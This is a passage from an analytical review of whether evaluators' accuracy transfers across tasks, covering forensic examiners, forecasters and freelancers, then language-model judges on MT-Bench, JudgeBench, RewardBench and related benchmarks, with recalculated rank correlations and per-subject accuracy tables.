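Growns and colleagues also found that the best examiners in their own discipline were apparently not the best outside it, with a correlation of −0.09 (95% confidence interval about −0.30 to 0.13). Taken at face value, this means that examiners' performance in their own discipline does not help predict which of them will do well on unfamiliar material, even though examiners as a group do well on it.

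There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. Each test had only 40 pairs, so a fingerprint examiner who is right 93% of the time makes about three errors. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would give equally skilled examiners a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.6 in d′. The fingerprint examiners' standard deviation was 0.61, so their scores may have contained very little information about who was better. Growns and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that training had brought examiners to a similar level and so restricted the range of scores.

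Combining the three disciplines may also have lowered the correlation. Growns and colleagues describe standardising scores against the novices' mean and standard deviation. On that scale, the average fingerprint examiner would score about 4.1 inside their discipline and 0.7 outside it, while the average face examiner would score 0.8 and 2.0. If the researchers put all the scores on this scale, those group differences would lower the overall correlation, even if the best fingerprint examiners were also the best in their group at faces and firearms. The fingerprint examiners' 4.1 is high largely because novices are close to guessing on fingerprints.

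Examiners' accuracy outside their discipline correlated at 0.30 with their accuracy on the novel objects, so the general ability seen in novices was still present. Their accuracy inside their discipline correlated at 0.20 with their accuracy on the novel objects. The study's abstract describes this as an association, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.064).

All these analyses were exploratory, because the researchers had planned to recruit 50 examiners from each discipline and changed their approach when they couldn't.

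It also isn't clear where the examiners' general advantage came from. Training in one discipline may teach people how to compare any two images, for example by checking one feature at a time, or people with a talent for matching may be more likely to become examiners. Growns and colleagues cite some earlier findings that favour talent. Differences between fingerprint trainees before training predicted how well they did later, and face examiners with longer careers weren't more accurate. But neither finding rules out a benefit from training, and examiners may also have brought professional habits, such as taking their time, that paid online volunteers lacked.

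The explanation matters when choosing evaluators for a new task. If talent is the reason, a short test of general matching ability could find good people who have never worked in forensics. If training is the reason, hiring people with experience in some other material would make more sense. Growns and colleagues recommend recruiting trainees partly on natural ability but advise against letting examiners work outside the discipline they trained in.

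### Forecasters who change topics

Forecasting is another kind of judgement that researchers can check, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reported on 284 experts who made tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics over almost two decades. They made forecasts both within and outside their specialties, so a specialist on one region might also make predictions about another.

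Experts forecasting within their specialty were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but worse than simple statistical rules. Accuracy carried over from one topic to another, but the experts had no impressive general skill. Specialist knowledge added little to their forecasts, and they had little accuracy to lose by changing topics, much as in lie detection.

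Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds made better forecasts than those who explained most events with one big theory. Those with one big theory did particularly badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, perhaps because their knowledge gave them more ways to defend the theory.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and others, provides stronger evidence of lasting individual skill. It entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about elections, wars, treaties, markets and many other subjects. The project scored their forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. A forecast of 80% scores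 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 forecasters and 199 questions over two years and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Tetlock later put the correlation between a forecaster's results in one year and the next at about 0.65. Each year the project named the top 2% or so "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year, when almost none would have by luck alone.

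These results don't quite show that good forecasters are good at every topic, though they are sometimes taken as proof of it. The questions changed from year to year but always covered a broad mix of subjects, so a forecaster who was excellent on economics and poor on wars could have had a similar average both years. As with the forty assorted grading tasks mentioned earlier, a stable average doesn't prove that a single ability produced it. A direct test would compare each person's accuracy on economic questions with their accuracy on wars, after correcting for the small number of questions in each group.

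The project also put superforecasters in teams with each other, which probably explains part of their year-to-year consistency. Even so, narrow expertise seems unlikely to explain most of their success, because the questions covered so many countries and subjects that nobody could have been a specialist in more than a few.

### Freelancers who change categories

Online labour markets offer much larger samples. Freelancers build up ratings from past employers, and many apply for work in categories that are new to them. Panagiotis Kokkodis and Panos Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, studied more than a million completed jobs on oDesk, which later became part of Upwork. Freelancers mostly produce work rather than rate it, but an employer using their ratings to hire for a new category faces the same problem as someone choosing an evaluator for a new subject.

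Suppose a freelancer has an average rating of 4.9 out of 5 for data entry and applies for a programming job. A simple reputation system would show the 4.9 and leave the employer to assume that it applies. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis instead assumed that each freelancer has a separate, hidden quality in each category of work. Their models estimated the freelancer's quality in programming partly from the records of others who had done both. The 4.9 would count for a lot if freelancers with high ratings in data entry usually went on to get high ratings in programming, and for little otherwise. Some versions also let a freelancer's quality change over time.

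The best models predicted future ratings up to 25% more accurately than simple averages of past feedback. A reputation in one category therefore helps predict ratings in another, but how much it helps depends on the pair of categories. The same approach could work for evaluators if enough of them had worked on both the old task and the new one.

The labour-market results are a limited measure of skill. Employers' ratings reflect satisfaction rather than accuracy, and on sites like this most ratings are high, so they vary little. Freelancers also choose which categories to enter. A data-entry worker who can't program is unlikely to apply for programming jobs, so those who do switch probably maintain their quality better than the average data-entry worker would.

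### What may be general and what is local

There is fairly good evidence for a general perceptual ability, but only across matching tasks. Nothing in these studies suggests that someone good at comparing fingerprints would also be good at checking an argument.

Care is plausibly a general trait, but researchers have seldom measured it well. The motivation questionnaire that novices filled in may not capture whether someone checks each detail. The Good Judgment Project recorded behaviour closer to what most people mean by care, and found that people who spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. Effort may also depend on the task. The forensic examiners' motivation correlated at 0.27 with accuracy in their own discipline, and Growns and colleagues note that examiners may have been more motivated there than elsewhere.

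Among medical students, some habits may vary less between cases than others. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* compared the problems of students who had failed, across three cases. Seven of the 14 problems with interviewing patients were more common in some cases than others, but none of the problems with physical examination or professionalism were. Unlike a respectful manner, knowing what to ask depends on what might be wrong with the patient. However, the paper compared only how common each problem was, not whether the same students had it each time.

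There is better evidence that statistical reasoning is a general skill, at least in forecasting. The Good Judgment Project gave some volunteers less than an hour of training in probability, including how to start from base rates and average several estimates. Over four years, the trained groups' Brier scores were slightly better (by 6–11%) than those of untrained groups, on questions about subjects the training hadn't covered.

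Knowledge of features and how common they are is much more specific to an examiner's own field. Earlier research that Growns and colleagues cite found that fingerprint and document examiners know better than novices how often features occur in their own material, but not in other material. Fingerprint examiners are also faster or more accurate than novices at finding details in fingerprints, but have no such advantage with other images. Both novices and examiners can add to this knowledge through training. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, people learned to use the most informative fingerprint features, with face matching as a control task.

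An invented example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose two prints share a feature, half of all pairs come from the same source, and prints from the same source always share the feature. If one person in 100 has the feature, the probability that the prints come from the same source is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 99%. If one person in two has it, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. An examiner who wrongly believes the feature is rare will be 99% sure when they should be 67% sure, even if their eyesight, care and arithmetic are perfect. An expert who moves to new material can easily make this mistake, because a feature that was rare in the old material may be common in the new.

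## Do language-model judges that do well on one benchmark do well on others?

Language-model judges are much easier to test on new material than fingerprint examiners are, because the same model can mark thousands of cases on any subject in a day. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments, most of them repeats to check for consistency and position bias, and calculated accuracy from about 120,000.

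### Three benchmarks with different answer keys

In all three benchmarks, the judge reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. What counts as "better" differs.

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The label records which answer a human expert preferred, or that the expert called a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. The label records which answer is objectively correct, whichever one people might like more.
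- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. One answer in each pair carries the label "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Norman and colleagues ranked the judges on each benchmark by Cohen's kappa and concluded that the rankings do not transfer. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. The table gives the kappas of seven judges, with their ranks in brackets.

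| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
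| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 (19) | 0.325 (17) | 0.622 (20) |

The abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but the main results give 15, for Llama 3.3 70B, which falls from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The 14 may come from an earlier ranking that left out Claude Sonnet 4, without which Llama would be 19th on JudgeBench. That omission would also explain why the text places Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on every benchmark when the full table has it fourth on RewardBench.

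### Most of the disagreement involves MT-Bench

The largest move is a poor summary of 21 judges, because one unusual judge can produce it. A rank correlation uses all of them. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of judges and d is the difference between a judge's two ranks. Between JudgeBench and RewardBench, the squared differences in the published ranks add up to 166, so ρ is 1 − 996/9,240, or 0.89.

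The correlations below are calculated from the published table because Norman and colleagues don't report them. The last column replaces kappa with the share of verdicts that match the label, excluding cases that the human experts called ties.

| Benchmarks compared | Rank correlation by kappa | Rank correlation by plain agreement |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench and RewardBench | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 0.51 | 0.63 |
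| MT-Bench and RewardBench | 0.51 | 0.73 |

A correlation of 0.89 is hard to reconcile with the claim that rankings don't transfer. No judge moves more than six places between JudgeBench and RewardBench, so the large changes in rank all involve MT-Bench. Even there the correlation is positive, and Llama alone accounts for a good part of the shortfall. Without Llama, the kappa correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench rises from 0.51 to 0.62.

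These figures are uncertain because they are based on only 21 judges. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.96 for the figure of 0.89, and 0.1 to 0.8 for the figure of 0.51. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the judges as independent even though several come from the same developer.

Ties seem to explain some of the disagreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with the experts on 84.9% of the cases they didn't call ties. If chance agreement were about a third, as Norman and colleagues assume, kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77. The published kappa is 0.511, so it presumably includes the ties. A judge that rarely declares a tie would then lose points on MT-Bench however well it picks winners, but not on the other two benchmarks, where one answer is always labelled better. This may be why both MT-Bench correlations are higher in the last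 column.

MT-Bench scores are also close together. The judges in 8th and 17th place have kappas of 0.451 and 0.430. A kappa 0.016 higher would have moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from 15th to about 8th, and a difference that small could easily come from chance in which cases were chosen. On JudgeBench, the same 21 judges' scores range from 0.271 to 0.875, so a similar change would rarely move a judge by more than a place or two.

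### Liking an answer and checking it

Close scores can't explain Llama's fall. Its kappa is slightly above average on MT-Bench but far below average on JudgeBench. Llama's raw agreement with the experts' preferences on MT-Bench is 84%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's 85%. On JudgeBench, where guessing would get 50%, Llama picks the correct answer 66% of the time and Opus 96%.

The most likely reason is that the benchmarks measure different abilities. A judge can often predict which answer a person will prefer from the answers' tone, layout and apparent completeness. But it may have to solve a math problem itself to tell which of two solutions is correct, and a weaker model often can't. Norman and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to both this difference and the closely packed scores.

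If preference and correctness are different targets, a more capable judge could match people's preferences less well. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found something like this with newer models. Han and Kim had five judges choose between the answers in 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, agreed with the votes better (kappa 0.27) than two larger and newer models from the same developer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.22) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.20).

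Han and Kim point out that this shows which judges' preferences are closer to the voters', not which judges' verdicts are more correct. Each label is also just one user's vote, which limits how well any judge can do. But the ordering differs from MT-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both had higher kappas than Haiku 4.5. The models are a generation apart, so the comparison isn't clean, but it does suggest that a judge's rank on one preference benchmark may not hold on another, especially if experts labelled one and ordinary users the other.

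Some of the differences between benchmarks may come from how Norman and colleagues ran the models. To keep the judges comparable, they switched off or restricted the step-by-step reasoning that several models do before answering. DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning off, fell from 3rd on MT-Bench to 13th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. The paper's list of limitations includes MiniMax among the restricted models, but the table of settings shows no restriction for it and notes its "verbose output". Reasoning at length would presumably help more with checking a proof than with predicting a preference, so part of a model's apparent strength or weakness on a benchmark may be an effect of the settings.

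### The best judges are hard to put in order

The 0.89 correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench arises mainly because both benchmarks separate weak judges from strong ones. The rank correlation is only about 0.24 among the ten judges with the highest kappas on JudgeBench, compared with 0.86 among the other eleven.

Range restriction accounts for some of this drop, because the top ten judges' kappas on JudgeBench have about half the standard deviation of all 21 judges' kappas. The Pearson correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.84 across all 21 judges, and halving the spread would lower it to about 0.62 even if nothing else changed. The actual correlation for the top ten is 0.36, but with only ten judges, chance could easily account for the remaining difference.

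The top ten judges also score closer together on RewardBench, where their kappas span 0.07, than on JudgeBench, where they span 0.27. Eight of the ten have RewardBench kappas between 0.871 and 0.898. With 2,981 cases, a kappa of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.009 from the random choice of cases. The standard deviation of those eight kappas is also about 0.009, so eight equally good judges might have produced a similar spread. The order of these eight on RewardBench could therefore be mostly noise.

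The changes in rank could also reflect real differences between judges. All the judges saw the same pairs, so they shared some of the luck, and the gaps between them are less noisy than the standard error suggests. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, is 8th on JudgeBench and 2nd on RewardBench. It might be particularly good at the kind of cases in RewardBench, or it might have gained a point or two of kappa by luck.

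The published table has only one kappa for each judge on each benchmark, so we can't separate lasting task-specific ability from noise. Studies with a single session per task have the same problem with human evaluators. The confidence interval for the 0.24 correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, which is consistent with either no relationship or a strong one.

Norman and colleagues say they will release every verdict, and they suggest a full breakdown of the variance as future work. Researchers could use the verdicts to split RewardBench randomly into two halves and compare how the top judges rank in each. If the order stayed the same, it would be real and the low correlation with JudgeBench would point to specific strengths, but if it changed, it would be noise. Having only ten strong judges would still be a problem.

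Few people choose between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy alone. Someone building an evaluation usually has a shortlist of strong models, so the 0.24 is more relevant to them than the 0.89. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if the average correlation between benchmarks were 0.24, it would take about 13 of them to rank judges with a reliability of 0.8. It would take three if the correlation were 0.64, the average of the three kappa correlations for all 21 judges.

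### Is there a general ability to judge?

Across the full range of models, the correlations suggest a broad ability that helps on every benchmark. The reason may simply be that newer and larger models are better at most things, including judging. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, in order of release, have kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench and 0.75, 0.81 and 0.88 on RewardBench. But on MT-Bench their kappas are nearly equal, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

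A single general factor would reproduce all three kappa correlations if JudgeBench and RewardBench each had a loading of 0.94 and MT-Bench had a loading of 0.54. The factor would then account for 88% of the variance in ranks on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 29% on MT-Bench. This fit is weak evidence for a general factor, because three loadings can be chosen to match almost any three positive correlations.

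The correlations are also much higher than those for human evaluators, such as 0.46 for ratings of two jobs, 0.34 for forensic matching and 0.19 for judging people. This gap could arise even if judging is no more general a skill in models than in people. The 21 models range from a small one with 8 billion parameters to the strongest available in early 2026, so they differ in ability far more than a group of students or trained raters would. Each model also judged hundreds or thousands of cases, so its scores are less noisy than those of a person who took a short test.

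*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence for a general factor because it uses six benchmarks. Seven judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, saw every pair of answers in both orders and got credit for a pair only if they picked the better answer both times. The 15 rank correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00.

Two of the six benchmarks were JudgeBench and a harder version called JudgeBench-Pro, whose pairs contain features meant to mislead judges. The seven judges ranked the same on both. The table shows the share of pairs each judge got right in both presentation orders, with the JudgeBench-Pro figures calculated from the published drops in score.

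| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 7.5% |

The seven judges ranked in the same order on JudgeBench-Pro as on JudgeBench, but their accuracy did not carry over. Four of them did worse on JudgeBench-Pro, the harder version, than a judge guessing at random, which would be right in both orders on 25% of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was two points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on JudgeBench but nineteen behind on JudgeBench-Pro. A user who knew only the JudgeBench scores could have picked the best judge for the new task but could not have estimated how often it would be right.

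The two studies' results for MT-Bench conflict. Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.93 with both JudgeBench and RewardBench. Six of their seven judges are also in Norman and colleagues' table, and the kappas of those six on MT-Bench and JudgeBench have a correlation of −0.60. Six judges are too few for that figure to mean much by itself, but sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the studies when the models are the same.

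Li and colleagues' method probably affected their results. They made judges choose A or B, with no ties, and their prompt asked for the answer that was "more accurate, complete, and reliable". That may have pushed the judges to check for correctness even on MT-Bench. Their scoring also gives no credit to a judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places, so a judge's score depends on its consistency as well as its accuracy. Either choice could make the same models' results look more alike across benchmarks.

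A judge's stability when the answers swap places seems to carry over moderately well between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 judges changed their verdicts after a swap, and the rates on MT-Bench and JudgeBench have a rank correlation of about 0.66. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models also ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, although two were almost tied on MT-Bench. Susceptibility to position bias is therefore partly a trait of the model, but its size also depends on the task, since all four models changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench.

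### A skill on which the weaker judges scored higher

One result from Li and colleagues seems to conflict with a general factor. They built their own benchmark by planting one of four kinds of error in otherwise correct answers. The judge had to notice something wrong in the text for three kinds, such as an invented fact, and a missing essential qualification for the fourth, such as a statement that a treatment doesn't apply to certain patients.

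Across the seven judges, those that were better at catching invented facts tended to be worse at catching omissions (rank correlation −0.86). On a smaller, harder set of 139 pairs, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall accuracy (51%) but the second highest on omissions (52%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (76%) but only 37% on omissions.

This evidence doesn't justify choosing GPT-4o-mini to find omissions. Its scores of 52% on omissions and 51% overall are about what guessing would produce. It beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet scored below chance, preferring the answer with the missing qualification more often than not. In this set, a model had also added a minor flaw to each good answer and some correct extra information to each bad one, so in some pairs the supposedly worse answer may arguably have been better. There were only 30 omission pairs, and the confidence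 intervals for all seven judges overlap.

Even so, this is a warning about relying on a general factor. Strong judges can share a blind spot, and an average over many benchmarks won't reveal it if few of the cases test for it.

### Other comparisons across datasets

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit, compared eight judges on four datasets, with two other models for reference. No model came first on all four. GLM-5.1 led on two, and MiniMax M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro led on one each.

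A change of winner is weak evidence against a general ability, because luck partly decides which of several nearly equal judges comes first. The audit's results for Qwen3 models are more informative, because these models share a design and the largest has about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead) | 46% | 68% |
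| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 63% | 69% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 78% | 77% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 60% | 53% |

The larger model is clearly better on LLMBar and somewhat better on the Arena votes. The smaller model scored higher on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict, but those differences are within the margin of error. This suggests that these two datasets do little to distinguish strong judges from weak ones. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge agreed with the human labels slightly better than the humans agreed with each other (kappas of 0.62 and 0.56), so a better judge would have little room to score higher.

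The audit does contain some evidence of a broad ability. On LLMBar, the more accurate of the eight judges changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was swapped (a correlation of −0.96).

JUDGE-BENCH (Bavaresco and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 evaluation tasks. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* that reliability in JUDGE-BENCH varied substantially with the dataset, the property being judged, the model and the kind of human annotation. Norman and colleagues cite Bavaresco and colleagues' advice to validate a judge against human labels from the task in question before using it. However, variation between datasets is mainly evidence about how reliable judges are on each dataset, not about whether they keep the same ranking across datasets.

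### What item-response models measure

Item-response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, seems well suited to determining whether model judges have a general ability, but most studies applying it to judges so far have used it for other purposes.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, analysed seven judges that rated summaries, conversations, general answers and images. In their model, the probability that a judge gives a piece of work at least k points is

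P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β_k))

Here θ is the quality of the work, β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of awarding k points, and α is how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality. Choi and colleagues fitted the model to each judge's ratings under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A reliable judge should measure θ about equally well under all four.

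Choi and colleagues found that no judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion, and that a judge could pass on one criterion and fail badly on another within the same benchmark. They treat variation between prompts as acceptable if it measures below 0.10. When GPT-4o-mini rated summaries, its variation was 0.04 for relevance and 0.92 for factual consistency. They also measured the distance between the spread of each judge's quality estimates and the spread of human raters' estimates, with 0 meaning a perfect match. This distance depended much more on the task than on the judge. All seven judges were between 0.54 and 0.57 when rating whether a reply in a conversation used the facts supplied, and between 0.15 and 0.29 when rating the coherence of general answers.

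This suggests that task difficulty (V_T) varies more than general ability (V_E). The result again concerns level, not rank order, so it doesn't count against a general factor. It doesn't support one either, because θ describes the work being judged, not the judge. The distance measure doesn't capture accuracy on individual cases, since a judge could match the spread of human ratings exactly while giving the high ratings to the wrong answers.

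Cong and colleagues asked whether models and people find the same cases hard to judge. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the ratings that 17 open models and eight people gave 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of each summary's quality correlated at 0.37. The researchers measured how hard each summary was to judge by the typical gap between the ratings it received and those the Rasch model predicted. This measure of difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between the two groups.

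The mismatch depended on the criterion. By the researchers' cut-off, 75% of summaries were hard for the models to rate on factual consistency, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. A benchmark built from cases that people find easy could therefore be hard for models. The analysis treats the 17 models as a group, with no term for one model being especially good at one criterion, so it can't show whether the same models did best on all four criteria.

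*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) comes closer to a test of general ability. Like Engelhard's model of human raters' accuracy, it gives each grading model an ability and each student answer a difficulty. Researchers could extend this approach to many benchmarks by adding a judge-by-benchmark term. If that term were small among strong judges once noise was removed, one ability score would be enough to choose between those judges.

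## On which subjects and formats is the same language-model judge accurate?

Someone who has already chosen a judge mostly needs to know how often it will be right on their own kind of work, which a ranking of judges doesn't show. The most useful studies for this test the same judge on different kinds of work. JudgeBench allows this comparison within a single benchmark because it covers four subjects.

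### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built pairs in four steps from existing sets of hard questions with known answers. They used college-level exam questions for knowledge, logic puzzles and similar problems for reasoning, competition problems for mathematics, and programming-contest problems for coding.

1. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
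2. An automatic checker marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini marked them too, and the researchers dropped any answer on which the two disagreed, usually because odd formatting had confused the checker.
3. The researchers discarded questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
4. For each remaining question, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

The 350 pairs of answers cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they are similar in style and a judge can use little except correctness to tell them apart.

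Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. It got credit if it chose the correct answer both times, or if it chose it once and declared a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a guessing rate of 50%, but guessing would score about 25% under this rule. The 50% baseline is correct for reward models, which aren't affected by the order.

The first four judges below date from 2024 and the last two from January 2025, so these results are now history.

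| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49% | 43% | 64% | 26% |
| o1-preview | 66% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally accurate on every subject, but most of the other judges were not. Coding was Gemini 1.5 Pro's worst subject and o3-mini's best, so one judge's weak subject doesn't predict another's. The coding figures are rough because they rest on only 42 pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 11 of them right, or 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 41%, which is still clearly below its 64% in mathematics.

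Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning but by only 5 on knowledge.

A judge's measured accuracy on hard questions also depends partly on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers in the original pairs, and this affected the scores because all the pairs come from questions on which GPT-4o is unreliable. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet judged 64% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 45% of its own, while GPT-4o judged 57% of its own pairs correctly and 54% of Sonnet's.

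### A near-perfect score that did not carry over

Leading models have since come close to a perfect score on JudgeBench. In the study by Norman and colleagues described in the previous section, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 96% of the time.

JudgeBench gave reason to doubt that high scores on one benchmark carry over to another. When it came out, the best reward models had scored up to 97% on the math and coding parts of the original RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the best of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored 64% overall, and four of the five got exactly half of the coding pairs right, the same as guessing would give.

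In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop with newer judges. They built 5,352 pairs from programming-contest problems and tested 26 judges on three tasks without letting the judges run code.

- In code generation, the judge reads a problem and two programs and picks the one that works.
- In code repair, it also sees a faulty program and its error message, and picks the fix that works.
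- In unit-test generation, it reads a problem and two test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and picks the one with the correct output.

Models newer and stronger than GPT-4o wrote the new benchmark's answers, so the errors are often subtle. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 79% and 85% on this benchmark. Jiang and colleagues describe the model as near-perfect on JudgeBench, but they were comparing coding problems and probably mean only those, because Li and colleagues measured it at 87% on the whole of JudgeBench.

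The table shows four judges with results on both benchmarks. The JudgeBench figures for the two Gemini models come from Li and colleagues, and the two Claude figures may be for different releases of the model.

| Judge | JudgeBench, all subjects | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 77% | 77% | 70% |
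| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 57% | 59% | 59% | 49% |

The drop is larger than it looks. Jiang and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy over the two orders, so guessing would score 50% on their benchmark but only 25% on JudgeBench. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to judge, was well above guessing on JudgeBench and no better than guessing on unit tests. If Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82% over the two orders, it was right in both orders on somewhere between 64% and 82% of pairs. (The low end assumes that every error occurred in only one of the two orders, and the high end that every error occurred in both.)

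Accuracy didn't always carry over between the three coding tasks either. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, were within three points of each other on code generation (71% and 73%) and code repair (72% and 74%). On unit tests, Qwen3-8B scored 54% and AceReason-Nemotron-14B scored 75%, a gap that their results on the other two tasks gave no reason to expect. The unit-test task had 840 pairs, so chance can't explain a 21-point difference.

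The judges also did better on some models' code than on others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 90% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, and about 70% of the time when it had written them itself. The average for 12 judges also fell, from 79% to 65%, so the drop isn't mainly due to Gemini judging its own work. Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by difficulty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 99% of the easy code-generation pairs correctly and 62% of the hard ones. Some of that drop follows from how they defined difficulty, which was by how many strong judges got a pair right.

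The published version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the models were also sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. Neither affects whether a program works, so the same judge's accuracy could differ between two sets of equally correct programs.

### Judging answers against supplied documents

Many systems now answer questions from documents that they receive with the question, and a judge then has to decide whether the answer fits the documents. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built 2,000 pairs to test this. They told the judges to apply four criteria in order:

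1. If one answer declines to answer, decide whether the documents contain enough information to answer.
2. If both give an answer, prefer the one that the documents support.
3. If the documents support both equally, prefer the more complete one.
4. If both are equally complete, prefer the shorter one.

The pairs fall into eight groups of about 250, and each group tests one criterion. A judge got credit for a pair only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

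| What the better answer does | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when the documents allow it | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| Declines when they don't | 48% | 52% | 11% |
| Stays faithful to the documents (questions) | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Stays faithful to the documents (summaries) | 59% | 50% | 48% |
| Is more complete (questions) | 48% | 41% | 37% |
| Is more complete (summaries) | 64% | 61% | 41% |
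| Is more concise (questions) | 15% | 20% | 22% |
| Is more concise (summaries) | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Average | 55% | 52% | 40% |

JudgeBench used nearly the same scoring rule, and both judges with results on it scored much higher there. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73% and Skywork-Critic-70B scored 57%.

A judge that always preferred a substantive answer to a refusal would score 100% in the first row of the table and 0% in the second, without reading the documents. Skywork-Critic-70B came close to this. A jet-engine mechanic who is generally quick to fail steps has the same kind of bias. Anyone who tested Skywork-Critic-70B only on questions that the documents could answer would think it was a good judge of refusals.

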